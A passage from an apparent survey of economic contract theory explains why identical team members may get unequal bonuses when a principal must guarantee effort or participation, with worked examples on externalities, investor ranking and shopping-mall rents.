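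Elimination doesn't rule out shirking at these bonuses. The manager can imagine that both juniors shirk, each expecting the other to work alone. The juniors can't both be right, but each belief is possible on its own. To guarantee effort in a team that reasons this way, the principal has to raise the manager's bonus to 3, for a total of 7.

Signals cause a smaller problem. Suppose a random rota tells each junior to work alone 45% of the time and nobody to work the other 10%. Each member hears only his own instruction. A junior who hears "shirk" knows that the other is probably working, so his own effort would add only about 0.23 on average. The manager's would add about 0.24. Both figures are below 1/4, so everyone follows the rota. Wu finds that a bonus of about 2.1 for the manager prevents such arrangements, bringing the total to about 6.1.

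Wu suggests using rationalizability for teams whose members have never worked together, and correlated equilibrium for experienced teams that can talk. In this example, talk makes effort slightly more expensive to guarantee under correlated equilibrium, because members can use it to arrange the rota. Under strong equilibrium, talk makes effort cheaper to guarantee, because members can use it to agree on a joint change of plan. They would abandon the rota, since every member would earn more if all three worked.

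## Why identical members may be paid unequally

The cheapest guarantee in the two-member benchmark gives one member 4 and the other 2, although both have the same effort cost and the same influence on the project. Winter showed in *Incentives and Discrimination* (*American Economic Review*, 2004) that this inequality is unavoidable. If each member received 3 instead, a member who expects his colleague to shirk would get 0.75 by shirking too and only 0.5 by working, so joint shirking would still be an equilibrium.

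The members choose at the same time and the project needs both tasks, so the better-paid member has no special information or importance. He gets more only because one of them must be willing to work without relying on the other.

### The cheapest guarantee

Suppose k of a member's colleagues work and the other n − k − 1 shirk. The project succeeds with probability α^(n−k−1) if he works and α^(n−k) if he shirks, so his effort adds α^(n−k−1)(1−α). The bonus that makes him indifferent is therefore

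v(k) = c / [α^(n−k−1)(1−α)].

v(k) falls as k rises, because a member's effort is worth more when fewer of the other tasks depend on luck. With three members and the values from the running example, v(0) = 8, v(1) = 4 and v(2) = 2.

Winter proved that the cheapest way to guarantee that everyone works is to promise v(0) to one member, v(1) to another, and so on down to v(n−1). With the usual tiny extra added, these amounts are enough because the member with v(0) works whatever the others do, the member with v(1) can rely on the first to work, and the member with v(2) can rely on both.

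To guarantee effort, the principal must set bonuses that rule out certain outcomes, and those outcomes show why no cheaper bonuses would work.

1. If everyone shirks, somebody must gain by working alone. His bonus is therefore at least v(0). Call him member 1.
2. If only member 1 works, somebody must again want to change his choice. It isn't member 1, who is willing to work alone, so one of the others must want to join him. That person's bonus is at least v(1). Call him member 2.
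3. If only members 1 and 2 work, both want to continue, since each one's effort makes the other's more valuable. A further member must therefore want to join them, and his bonus is at least v(2).
4. The argument continues until everyone works. Each step brings in a new member, so the n bonuses must add up to at least v(0) + v(1) + … + v(n−1).

This is a divide-and-conquer scheme. Ilya Segal had found the same logic in contracts where the principal can see what each person does, and Winter showed that it also applies when effort is hidden and pay depends only on the joint result.

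The proof settles the amounts but not who gets which. Three identical members can fill the three places in six ways, all equally cheap.

In the benchmark model, each bonus is 1/α times the next one down, where α is the chance that a shirker succeeds anyway. With two members and an effort cost of 1, the bonuses at α = 0.9 are large but similar, at about 11.1 and 10. At α = 0.1 they are far apart, at about 11.1 and 1.1, because a member who can trust his colleague to work needs little more than his effort cost, while one who can't still needs a large bonus.

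### What the guarantee costs

The table compares total bonuses under four arrangements, with c = 1 and α = 1/2. In the last column, one person does all the tasks, at a cost of 1 each.

| Members or tasks | Equal bonuses that permit effort | Cheapest guarantee | Cheapest guarantee with equal bonuses | One person does everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 24 | 3.43 |
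| 4 | 8 | 30 | 64 | 4.27 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 | 10,240 | 10.01 |

Winter includes the one-person case as a comparison. If one person handles all three tasks, he succeeds for certain by working on all of them, and with probability 1/8 by working on none. He therefore works if b − 3 is at least b/8, which requires a bonus of 3/(1 − 1/8), or about 3.43. (Doing only one or two of the tasks would leave him worse off than doing none.)

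In the three-task row, splitting the work among three people raises the principal's cost from 3.43 to 6 even if they trust each other, because each can shirk on his own task while the others complete theirs. Protecting the principal against mistrust among them raises it from 6 to 14. A principal who could find one person with the time and skill for all three tasks would save most of the money.

The four employees in the hiring example would get bonuses of 16, 8, 4 and 2. Without bonuses, the team would still make a good hire one time in sixteen, so the guarantee is worthwhile only if a good hire is worth at least 32, eight times the total cost of effort. In a team of ten, a success would have to be worth more than 2,000. The guarantee therefore seems realistic for small teams, or for larger teams whose members depend on one another less than in the benchmark.

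### When equal pay is enough

The same reasoning applies to a general success function P(k), but the indifference bonus becomes c / [P(k+1) − P(k)]. Winter showed that equal bonuses can be the cheapest way to guarantee that everyone works only if the last increment, P(n) − P(n−1), is no larger than any earlier one.

Suppose all members get the same bonus b. If b is too small to make one of the increments worth a member's effort, the team can settle at that point, with the remaining members not working. So b must be large enough to make even the smallest increment worth the effort, and then everyone is willing to work whatever the others do. But if the smallest increment isn't the last one, the principal can save money by cutting one member's bonus. The others will all work anyway, so this member's effort adds the last increment, which is larger, and a smaller bonus is enough to make him work.

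If the last increment is the smallest, there is nothing to cut, because the bonuses that permit effort already guarantee it.

In the earlier experiment's three-person team with complementary efforts, the increments are 20, 25 and 35 percentage points. With c = 1, the cheapest guarantee therefore pays the members 5, 4 and about 2.86, or 11.86 in total. In the team with substitutable efforts, the increments come in the opposite order, and the cheapest guarantee pays each member 5, or 15 in total. Equal pay is optimal in this second team, but the total is higher because everyone's pay is based on the 20 points that the last member adds, whereas only one member of the complementary team needs as much as 5.

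In some teams, only some of the members receive equal bonuses. In Wu's three-person team that can deadlock over decisions, the guarantee of 7.5 consists of bonuses of 3, 3 and 1.5. Two members need bonuses large enough to work through the deadlock, and the third benefits from the certainty of their effort. Winter proved that every optimal scheme gives all n members different bonuses exactly when the increments keep rising.

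His result still allows unequal pay to be useful in some cases where efforts are substitutable. *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams* (Yildirim, 2023) studies a team that works over time towards a single breakthrough, such as a new drug. Members choose how hard to work, and the sum of their efforts determines how soon the breakthrough is likely to come. A patient member is tempted to wait for his colleagues to find it. Yildirim shows that the principal may do best to pick one "leader", who works harder for a larger bonus, and give the others a smaller one.

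For example, suppose two identical members have a discount rate of 5% and an effort cost of x^2.4/2.4 per period, and the principal wants a total effort of 1. By Yildirim's formula, getting half from each requires bonuses of about 6.38 each, or 12.76 in total. Getting 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other requires about 11.65 and 0.80, or 12.45 in total. The member who does nearly all the work gains little by waiting for the other to contribute, so a little more effort from him costs the principal less. This kind of inequality is easier to justify than Winter's because the better-paid member also does more. The inequality disappears if effort costs rise steeply enough or if members are impatient.

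### Small differences between members

If members' effort costs differ, the principal can no longer choose the ranking freely. In the two-member benchmark with costs of 1 and 2, the member ranked first needs four times his cost and the other needs twice his cost. Ranking the low-cost member first requires 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8, while the reverse order requires 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10. The larger multiple should therefore apply to the smaller cost. The same comparison between neighbours in the ranking determines the order in any team with complementary efforts.

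The low-cost member therefore gets the larger markup (his bonus divided by his effort cost), but not necessarily the larger bonus. With effort costs of 1 and 2, both members get a bonus of 4. With costs of 1 and 3, the low-cost member gets 4 and the other gets 6.

Tiny differences in members' cost of effort are enough to determine who gets the larger bonus. With three members whose costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, Winter calculates optimal bonuses of 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. A cost advantage of a thousandth of one percent roughly doubles a member's bonus.

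The order barely changes what the principal pays, though. The bonuses above total 14.00008, and even the worst order would bring the total to only 14.0002. A principal who couldn't measure costs that precisely, or who preferred to rank people by seniority, would lose at most about 0.0001. The theory gives a strong reason to rank members, but hardly any reason to put a particular person at the top when members are nearly identical.

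Members can also differ in how much their effort matters. Suppose effort costs each of the three members 1, but the probability that a shirker completes his task is 0.5 for the first member's task, 0.5001 for the second's and 0.5002 for the third's. The first member ranks highest because effort matters most where a shirker is least likely to succeed. The optimal bonuses, in the same order, are about 7.995, 3.999 and 2.001.

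The pattern can reverse when members differ more. *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents* (Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan, 2023) extends the benchmark to such teams and finds that the differences between members can make equal pay the cheapest guarantee. The table keeps member 1's chance of completing his task by luck at 1/2 and varies member 2's.

| Member 2's chance if he shirks | Member 1's bonus | Member 2's bonus |
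|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 2.67 | 4 |

As member 2's effort becomes less important, member 1 has less to fear from his shirking and will work for a smaller bonus. But member 2 needs a larger bonus, because his effort makes less difference to his chance of getting it. The pay gap therefore closes and then reopens in member 2's favor. If the principal only wanted to permit effort, the bonuses in the middle row would be 2 and 3, and the members would be paid equally only if they were equally important.

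Hoffman and colleagues apply this to professional basketball. In the 2021–22 season, every player on the championship team received the same playoff bonus of $371,233, although the players differed greatly in productivity. They calculate how productivity would have to fall from the best player to the fifteenth for equal bonuses to be optimal, and find that this pattern closely matches the typical one on real teams. The match is weak evidence that teams pay equally for the reason in the model. A custom of sharing prize money equally would produce the same bonuses whatever the players' productivity, and a basketball team can win even if one player plays badly.

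### In what sense this is discrimination

Winter calls a scheme discriminatory if it gives identical people different rewards, whether or not it involves prejudice or treats one social group worse than another. Winter uses the theory to suggest why organizations have hierarchies in which authority plays no role, and why top managers of the same firm get very different bonuses. Differences in ability or bargaining power could also explain the unequal bonuses. A more distinctive prediction is that pay should be more unequal among people whose work is complementary than among people who can replace one another.

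When every ranking of identical members costs the same, a principal can favour one group by putting its members at the top without losing any money. She can truthfully say that incentives required unequal bonuses, although they didn't require that particular ranking. She could instead draw lots in public before work begins, or rotate the positions from project to project. In the two-member benchmark, each member would then receive 3 on average, though he would still receive 4 or 2 on any one project.

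Whether the lower-paid member has a fair complaint depends on which scheme his pay is compared with. Equal bonuses that make effort possible but don't guarantee it would give him 2, the same as he gets now, so guaranteeing effort with unequal bonuses raises his colleague's pay without reducing his. But equal bonuses that guarantee effort would give him 4, so he could fairly object that he does the same work as his colleague and that the principal saves 2 at his expense.

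Members might also work less if they think their pay is unfair. The model excludes this by assuming that they care only about their own payoffs. Suppose each unit by which member 2's bonus falls short of his colleague's feels to him like a loss of 0.1. If success pays his colleague 4 and him 2, his bonus is worth only 1.8 to him, and he shirks. He needs a bonus of about 2.18, rather than 2, to work.

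Soubeyran, Quérou and Gueye (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Distribution of Rewards*, analyse such preferences in a related model where the principal can reward effort directly. They find that the ranking still holds, but its effects depend on what members care about. If members dislike being better or worse off than their colleagues, everyone needs a larger reward, and the rewards are less unequal than for selfish members. However, if members already have this dislike, strengthening it can widen the differences again.

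If members also want their colleagues to do well, and care most about those who have least, the principal can pay everyone less. Rewards are then more unequal than they would be for selfish members, because this concern reduces the lowest reward the most. Fairness concerns therefore don't necessarily lead a cost-minimizing principal to pay more equally. How people actually react to unequal bonuses has to be tested in experiments.

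A firm might also commit to equal pay, or to a limit on pay differences, and accept the expense. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*, mention Suma Wholefoods, a British cooperative that pays all its workers equally, and the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain, where the highest wage is between three and nine times the lowest. They calculate that when a team has two members, their efforts are not complementary and the principal only needs to permit effort, she could earn at most 1 + 1/√(β+1) times as much without the rule, where β is the maximum pay ratio. This is about 1.71 for equal pay, 1.5 for a ratio of 3 and 1.33 for a ratio of 8.

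*Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) shows that the largest possible loss from equal pay grows slowly with the number of members n, roughly as log n / log log n, even when each member's effort adds a fixed amount to the chance of success. The losses in both papers come entirely from differences between members, since identical members would get equal bonuses anyway. In Winter's benchmark, by contrast, the members are identical, yet guaranteeing their effort with equal bonuses costs 8 instead of 6.

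Winter's result also assumes that members see one another's bonuses and have no say in them. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, show that identical members should get equal bonuses if the principal can keep each contract private. Yuan achieves equal pay with public contracts by letting members choose between contracts.

### Choosing how to divide the work

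Winter takes the relation between effort and success as given, but a firm often shapes it by deciding how to divide a project into jobs. In *Incentives and discrimination: A functional optimization approach*, Hatakeyama (2025) lets the firm choose this relation along with the bonuses, and finds that the firm should then pay identical members equally.

In Hatakeyama's example, two consultants, Alice and Bob, have to prepare an analysis and a report. The chance of success equals the completed fraction of the less complete task. If Alice is responsible for the analysis and Bob for the report, the project always succeeds when both work and always fails otherwise. If they split each task evenly and only one of them works, the project succeeds half the time.

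With an effort cost of 1, no bonus can guarantee effort under the first arrangement. Alice's work is useless if Bob shirks, so she would shirk too if she expected him to. Under the second arrangement, each consultant's effort adds 1/2 whatever the other does, so a bonus of 2 each guarantees that both work.

A firm that only needs to permit effort can pay Alice and Bob 1 each when they specialize, just enough to cover their costs, but it still has to pay them 2 each when they share both tasks. Specialization is therefore cheaper if the firm can count on the consultants to trust each other, but sharing the tasks is safer if it can't.

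The general argument uses the ranking again. As members join one by one, the increments in the chance of success add up to at most 1, and each member needs a bonus of c divided by his increment. For a given sum of increments, the total of these bonuses is smallest when the increments are equal, because making them unequal raises one bonus by more than it lowers another. With n members, the best design has increments of 1/n and pays each member a bonus of nc. If c = 1, the total bonuses needed to guarantee effort are 4 for two members, 9 for three and 16 for four, compared with 6, 14 and 30 in the benchmark.

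Only part of this saving comes from making the increments equal. In the two-member benchmark, the project succeeds a quarter of the time even if nobody works. If the firm left that chance unchanged and only made the two increments equal, each would be 3/8 and the bonuses would total 5.33. The further fall to 4 comes from removing the chance of success without effort, which a firm may have no practical way of doing.

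Hatakeyama also assumes that changing the design costs nothing, but acknowledges that a real firm may have only a few designs to choose from or may have to pay for a better one. Two consultants may be able to share an analysis and a report fairly easily, but sharing every stage would be harder for the employees in the hiring example. All four would have to interview each candidate, and one person would still have to phone the candidate they chose. If the firm has to keep tasks separate and each task depends on the others, the reason for unequal bonuses remains.

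## When members matter to each other unequally

In the benchmark model, a member cares about his colleagues' effort only because it affects his chance of getting a bonus. But people often care who their colleagues are. A young researcher may take a job because a famous researcher works in the department, while the famous one hardly notices the newcomer. Bernstein and Winter (2012), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, ask how a principal should pay people who matter to each other unequally.

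In their model, the principal pays people for joining a project, which she can observe, and not for hidden effort. The rewards follow the same logic as Winter's ranking for hidden effort, because somebody has to be willing to act without relying on the others. But nobody can collect the payment by luck without joining, so the principal doesn't have to pay members the rent that comes from hidden effort.

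Each member either joins or stays out. If he stays out, he gets his outside option c, which is what he could earn elsewhere. If member i joins, he gets a payment from the principal plus a benefit w_i(j) for every other member j who joins. Economists call w_i(j) an externality because it is an effect of j's choice on someone else. The payment depends only on the member's own choice. It can be negative, as when a shop pays rent to be in a mall, but the principal can't charge people who stay out.

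Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, had already shown that many economic problems have this general form, including company takeovers, debt restructuring and the sale of licences to competing firms. Most of his results concern cases where the total payoff depends only on the total amount of trade. Bernstein and Winter's model is simpler in other ways, but it lets the benefits depend on who joins.

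### Comparing members in pairs

Suppose that three members each have an outside option of 10 and get the following benefits from one another.

| | If member 1 joins | If member 2 joins | If member 3 joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to member 1** | – | 1 | 2 |
| **Benefit to member 2** | 4 | – | 1 |
| **Benefit to member 3** | 3 | 2 | – |

If the principal only wants joint participation to be an equilibrium, she can deduct from each member's 10 everything he gains from the other two. The payments are then 7, 5 and 5, or 17 in total. But a member who expects the others to stay out would get at most 7 by joining, so everyone staying out is also an equilibrium.

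To guarantee participation, she needs one member who will join alone, and he must get the full 10. Someone else must then be willing to join him, and so on. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, found that every guarantee of this kind relies on such a sequence. With the ranking 1, 2, 3, the cheapest payments are:

- 10 for member 1, who can't count on anyone
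- 10 − 4 = 6 for member 2, who can count on member 1
- 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 for member 3, who can count on both

The total is 21. Under the reverse ranking, member 3 gets the full 10, member 2 gets 10 − 1 = 9 and member 1 gets 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, for a total of 26. The order therefore matters, unlike in a team of identical members.

For each pair of members, the principal can deduct only what the later member gains from the earlier one. She would therefore like to put i before j if j gains more from i than i gains from j. Bernstein and Winter then say that i "beats" j, as in a tournament. Here member 1 beats both of the others, and member 2 beats member 3.

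If the results contain no cycles (such as 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1), ranking members by number of wins gives the cheapest guarantee. Bernstein and Winter prove this by swapping members who are next to each other in the ranking.

1. Some member beats everybody else. Otherwise everyone would lose to someone, and by moving from each member to one who beats him, we would eventually return to a member we had already visited, which would be a cycle. Put the unbeaten member first, and repeat this with the remaining members. The result is a ranking in which everyone beats all those after him.
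2. Take any other ranking. Somewhere in it, a member j stands directly before a member i who beats him.
3. Exchange these two. Everybody else has the same people before him as he did previously, so only their two payments change. The principal used to deduct w_i(j) and can now deduct the larger amount w_j(i), so her total cost falls.
4. Repeat until no such pair remains. Every exchange saves money, and the process can end only at the ranking by wins.

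The order 3, 2, 1 costs 26. Exchanging members 2 and 3 lowers the total to 25. Then moving member 1 ahead of member 3 lowers it to 24, and moving him ahead of member 2 lowers it to 21.

### Why one-sided benefits save money

Bernstein and Winter also give a formula for the cost that doesn't require working out the ranking. Let K_agg be the sum of all the benefits in the table, and let K_asym be the sum of the differences within each pair. Without cycles, the cheapest guarantee costs

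n × c − ½ (K_agg + K_asym).

In the example, K_agg is 1 + 4 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 13, and K_asym is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The cost is therefore 30 − 9 = 21, as before. The formula works because the principal deducts the larger benefit in each pair, and the larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference.

Members 1 and 2 gain a total of 5 from each other, split 4 to 1. If they split it equally, the principal could deduct only 2.5, and the guarantee would cost 22.5. If member 2 received the whole benefit, the principal could deduct all 5, and the guarantee would cost 20. The payments that merely permit participation would total 17 in every case, because they deduct both benefits.

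In the original example, the guarantee costs 4 more than those payments, because the members keep the smaller benefit in each of the three pairs (1 + 2 + 1). Including what they gain from one another, members 1, 2 and 3 end up with 13, 11 and 10 respectively. If the benefit in each pair went only one way, the guarantee would cost nothing extra.

### Why popularity is the wrong measure

Bernstein and Winter measure a member's popularity by the total benefit he brings to the others, and show that ranking members' pay by popularity can give the wrong order.

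Suppose that member 3 gains 7 instead of 2 from member 2. Member 2 now brings the others a total of 8 and member 1 brings them 7, so member 2 is the most popular. But member 1 still beats member 2, because member 2 gains 4 from member 1, who gains only 1 from member 2. The ranking 1, 2, 3 still costs the least, with payments of 10, 6 and 0, or 16 in total. Putting member 2 first would raise the total to 19, with 10 paid to member 2, 9 to member 1 and 0 to member 3.

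Popularity doesn't account for what a member gains from the others. The principal saves money by making members who gain a lot from their colleagues rely on those colleagues, so a popular member who also gains a lot from the others may belong near the bottom.

Member 2's payment is still 6 even though he has become more popular, and the principal keeps the entire increase in member 3's benefit. A much smaller change could help member 2 more if it changed the result of a comparison. In the original example, if member 1's benefit from member 2 rises from 1 to 3.9, nobody's payment changes. If it rises to 4.1, member 2 beats member 1 and moves to the top of the ranking. His payment rises from 6 to 10, while member 1's falls from 10 to 5.9.

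Bernstein and Winter suggest that people may therefore invest in making themselves valuable to particular colleagues before the principal makes her offers, but they leave this earlier stage to future work. Someone just below the threshold has a strong reason to invest, while someone far below it has none.

### When the comparisons form a cycle

Now suppose that members 1 and 3 swap the benefits they get from each other in the original table, so that member 1 gains 3 from member 3, and member 3 gains 2 from member 1. Member 1 still beats member 2, and member 2 still beats member 3, but member 3 now beats member 1. Any ranking of the three must contradict at least one of these results.

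Contradicting a result costs the principal the difference between the two benefits. She should therefore find the cheapest set of results whose reversal leaves a ranking without cycles, and add its cost to the formula above.

| Ranking | Result it contradicts | Payments in order of rank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 beats 1 | 10, 6, 6 | 22 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 beats 3 | 10, 7, 5 | 22 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 beats 2 | 10, 8, 6 | 24 |

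The other three rankings each contradict two results and cost 23, 25 and 25. The principal is indifferent between the two cheapest rankings, but member 3 gets 6 under one and 10 under the other.

The Marquis de Condorcet faced a similar problem with elections in 1785. When voters compare candidates two at a time, a majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. As Bernstein and Winter explain, his method chooses the ranking for which the overridden majorities add up to the smallest total. Some methods for ranking sports teams minimize only the number of results they contradict. Using that number alone would be a mistake here, because all three rankings in the table contradict one result, but one ranking costs 2 more than the others.

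Swapping neighbours no longer guarantees finding the cheapest ranking. The ranking 2, 3, 1 costs 24, and each member beats the one directly after him, so swapping any two neighbours raises the cost to 25. A principal who only swaps neighbours would stop at 24, even though another ranking costs 22.

For three members, the principal can check all six rankings, but ten members have 3,628,800 rankings, and a hundred have about 10^158. Computer scientists call finding the best ranking the linear ordering problem. It is NP-hard, and nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The principal can still use the theory, because an imperfect ranking also guarantees that everyone joins. For each pair she puts in the wrong order, she loses only the difference between how much the two members matter to each other, which is small if they matter about equally.

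### When a single number ranks everyone

Cycles can't arise if each member's place in the ranking depends on a single number. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, studies a large class of problems where this is true, called weighted potential games. In these games, one function, the potential, describes everyone's incentives. When a member changes his action, his payoff changes by the change in the potential times his personal weight. Chan shows that the principal should rank members from lowest weight to highest.

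In a network, for example, suppose that each member i has a valuation v_i, which measures how much he cares about his connections, and an importance θ_i, which measures how much he contributes to them. If i and j are connected, i gains v_i × θ_j and j gains v_j × θ_i. By Bernstein and Winter's rule, i beats j if

v_i × θ_j < v_j × θ_i, or equivalently v_i/θ_i < v_j/θ_j.

A member's weight is the ratio of valuation to importance. The principal should start with members who contribute a lot but care little about the others.

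The number of connections doesn't affect the order. For example, suppose a central member has a valuation of 2 and is connected to three others, who each have a valuation of 1 and no other connections. Everyone has an importance of 1 and an outside option of 10. The central member brings the others a total benefit of 3, while each of them brings him 2, so he is the most popular. But he should come last, with a payment of 10 − 6 = 4, while the others get 10 each. The total is 34, compared with 37 if he came first. A well-connected member both gives and receives benefits through all his connections, and Chan shows that the two effects cancel out in the ranking.

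The two theories cover different cases. Chan's applies when members choose among many actions, some of which may make others less eager to act. But it doesn't cover the original three-member example, because no set of weights fits the benefits. Member 2 gains four times as much from member 1 as member 1 gains from him, so member 2's weight would have to be four times member 1's. By the same reasoning, member 3's weight would have to be twice member 2's, and therefore eight times member 1's. But member 3 gains only 1.5 times as much from member 1 as member 1 gains from him, so his weight would also have to be 1.5 times member 1's. Bernstein and Winter's comparisons work for any table of benefits, but only when members choose between joining and staying out.

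Chan also shows that these payments can be optimal even if the principal doesn't expect the worst. Suppose two identical members with an outside option of 10 each gain 4 if the other joins. The guarantee pays one of them 10 and the other 6, or 16 in total. The principal could instead split the 16 equally, paying 8 each, and each would join if he thought the other at least 50% likely to join. With less than 16 in total, staying out becomes the less risky equilibrium. If she expects them to choose that equilibrium, or is even more pessimistic, she can't improve on the guarantee. In the hidden-effort benchmark, by contrast, members with 50% confidence in each other would work for 5.33 in total, less than the 6 that the guarantee costs.

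### Investors of different size

In Chan's model, a member's payment doesn't depend on whether the project succeeds. *Raising Capital from Heterogeneous Investors* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2020) studies a firm that has no money of its own and can pay a return only if its project succeeds. If the project fails, the firm only refunds the investors' money. They could have earned a safe return elsewhere, so each worries that the others won't invest enough for the project to succeed.

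In an example from Halac and colleagues, a firm's project needs an unknown amount of capital, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. One investor has 10 and another has 20, and both could earn 10% safely elsewhere. If both invest, the project is certain to succeed, so a 10% return would be enough for each if they trusted the other to invest. To guarantee investment, the firm has to persuade one of them to invest even if the other doesn't.

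If the small investor goes first, the project has a one-in-three chance of succeeding with his money alone, so he needs a return of 30% on success. The large investor then accepts 10%, and the firm pays 3 + 2 = 5. If the large investor goes first, the chance is two in three, so he needs only 15%. The small investor then accepts 10%, and the firm pays 3 + 1 = 4. The second order is cheaper because the large investor's own money removes much of the risk he faces, so he gets the better rate.

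More generally, let F(X) be the chance that capital X is enough. An investor who brings the total up to X needs a return on success equal to the safe return divided by F(X). Halac and colleagues show that ranking investors from largest to smallest is cheapest if 1/F(X) is convex, which here means that it falls more slowly as X grows. Most commonly used distributions satisfy this condition.

The condition matters, though. Suppose that capital of 10 gave a 50% chance of success, 20 gave only 55%, and 30 again made success certain. The large investor would then need a return of about 18.2% to go first, at a total cost of 4.64. The small investor would need 20%, but on half as much money, which would bring the total cost down to 4, so the small investor should get the better rate.

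In the main example, the firm also pays less when the investors are more unequal. If they had 6 and 24 instead of 10 and 20, the large one would need a return of 12.5% and the total cost would fall from 4 to 3.6. A single investor with all 30 would cost 3. The gap between the two rates shrinks as the investors become more unequal, here from 5 percentage points to 2.5, but the firm still prefers to raise its money from the richest people available. Halac and colleagues conclude that protecting investors from strategic risk can make existing inequality worse. They point to private equity funds, which often offer large investors better terms. However, large investors may also get these terms by bargaining, which the model leaves out.

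### Whom to invite

A principal often chooses the members as well as their payments. Bernstein and Winter solve this backwards. For each possible group, they first find the cheapest guarantee, and the principal then picks the group whose revenue exceeds that cost by the most. (Choosing whom to motivate when effort is hidden raises further questions.)

Suppose that in the original three-member example, each member who joins brings the principal 8 in revenue. Inviting one member alone loses money, since he would cost 10. Inviting members 1 and 2 breaks even at 16, and the other pairs lose money. But inviting all three costs 21 and brings in 24. Adding member 3 to the first pair costs only 5 more because he has his own reasons to join and also gives the others a reason to join.

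A member's payment is therefore a poor guide to how much the principal would save by leaving him out. Member 1 gets 10, more than anyone else, but leaving him out would save only 3, because members 2 and 3 would together need 18 without him. Revenue would fall by 8, so the principal would be worse off by 5.

The principal doesn't always make the choice with the highest total payoff. If each member brought in only 6, all three together would produce 18 in revenue and 13 in benefits to one another, while giving up outside options worth 30. The total payoff would be 1, but the principal would invite nobody because guaranteeing that all three join costs 21. If she could rely on them to join for the lower total of 17, she would invite all three. Segal's 1999 analysis implies that a principal who can count on cooperation chooses efficiently as long as joining doesn't affect those who stay out.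 The inefficiency here comes entirely from the need for a guarantee.

Bernstein and Winter also consider people from two groups, A and B, where each person gains either 1 or 0 from another's presence. The table shows the cost of guaranteeing that ten guests attend a party if each could get 10 by staying away.

| Who benefits from whom | 10 from A | 5 from each | 10 from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests enjoy only their own group | 55 | 80 | 55 |
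| Guests enjoy only the other group | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Everyone enjoys only group A | 55 | 65 | 100 |

If guests prefer their own group, the host saves money by inviting only one group. At a singles party, where guests prefer the other group, an equal mixture is cheapest. If everyone wants to meet high-status guests (group A), she should invite mainly those, although the tenth one saves her nothing. A party with nine guests from A and one from B costs 55, the same as a party with ten from A, because the guest from B can come last and enjoys the company of all nine.

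These figures cover only the cost of attendance. A host who values a mixed party for its own sake might still pay the extra 25 in the top row.

Inviting rivals is more expensive. If two competing shoe shops each lose 2 from the other's presence and have an outside option of 10, each owner needs 12 to open in the same place. Neither will accept less if he expects the other to come, so ranking them saves nothing. But the organizer doesn't have to pay extra to guarantee that both open, since an owner willing to open alongside a rival would also open alone.

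People who stay out may also benefit from the project. For example, when an able buyer takes over a company, shareholders who keep their shares gain too. Suppose outsiders in the three-member example get half the benefits they would get by joining. The principal can then deduct only half as much as before, and the payments rise from 10, 6 and 5 to 10, 8 and 7.5. If outsiders get the full benefit, the principal must pay everyone 10, and the ranking no longer matters.

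In all these cases, the principal can pay everyone whose choice matters. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (2025) examines what she can guarantee when she cannot pay some of these people, such as consumers who may boycott a polluting firm.

### Shopping malls

Malls are a good place to look for these payments. A well-known department store, called an anchor, attracts customers who then visit the smaller shops. The smaller shops bring the anchor much less business, so the anchor beats them in Bernstein and Winter's tournament and should get the best terms.

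Bernstein and Winter, using data from *Contracts, externalities, and incentives in shopping malls* (Gould, Pashigian and Prendergast, 2005), report that anchor stores occupy over 58% of the space in a mall but pay only 10% of the rent. The other shops therefore pay about twelve times as much per square foot. In *Internalizing Externalities*, Pashigian and Gould (1998) estimated that anchors receive a discount of at least 72% per square foot compared with other shops.

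The rents fit the theory, but they don't show that mall owners are paying for a guarantee. Suppose an anchor gains nothing from a small shop, the shop gains 4 from the anchor, and each has an outside option of 10. The owner would offer terms worth 10 to the anchor and 6 to the shop whether she wanted to guarantee that both came or trusted them to come. To tell these two motives apart, one would need data on stores that benefit each other substantially, because a guarantee would then let some of them keep part of that benefit.

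Gould and colleagues interpret the contracts as an efficient way to price each store's effect on the others. They also find that the contracts encourage the stores and the mall's developer to put in effort after the stores move in. A model that covers only the decision to join leaves out this later effort.

Bernstein and Winter assume that one member's payment can't depend on whether another joins. If it could, the principal in the three-member example could promise 10 to each member who joined if anyone else stayed out, and 7, 5 and 5 to the three members if everyone joined. Nobody would then risk losing by joining, and she could guarantee full participation for a total of 17. In support of the assumption, they note that the data of Gould and colleagues, covering more than 2,500 stores in 35 American malls, show no sign of such conditions.

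Some leases, however, contain "co-tenancy" clauses, which let a store pay less rent if an anchor leaves, according to the trade magazine Shopping Centers Today. One adviser it quotes says a retail chain may find at any given time that 10 or 15 percent of its shopping centres have broken such a clause. Retailers in high demand can negotiate stronger terms, such as paying half rent if the owner hasn't replaced the anchor after about a year. Weaker tenants often have to prove that their sales have fallen.

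Clauses like these could change who gets the best terms. Suppose member 1 in the example is an anchor, and the other two contracts can depend on whether he joins. The principal can promise members 2 and 3 payments of 10 each if he stays out, and 6 and 5 respectively if he joins. Member 1 then knows they will join whatever he does, so he needs only 7 instead of 10, and the total falls from 21 to 18. He no longer gets anything extra for being willing to join first, and he still gets more than the others only because he gains less from them than they gain from him.

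## Keeping each member's contract private

The guarantees described so far rely on open contracts. In the two-member benchmark, the member with a bonus of 2 works because he can see that his colleague has a bonus of 4. But many employers try to stop their staff from learning one another's pay. *Providing Incentives with Private Contracts* (Buffa, Liu and White, 2022) cites a survey in which two thirds of private-sector employees reported that their employer discouraged them from discussing pay or might punish them for it.

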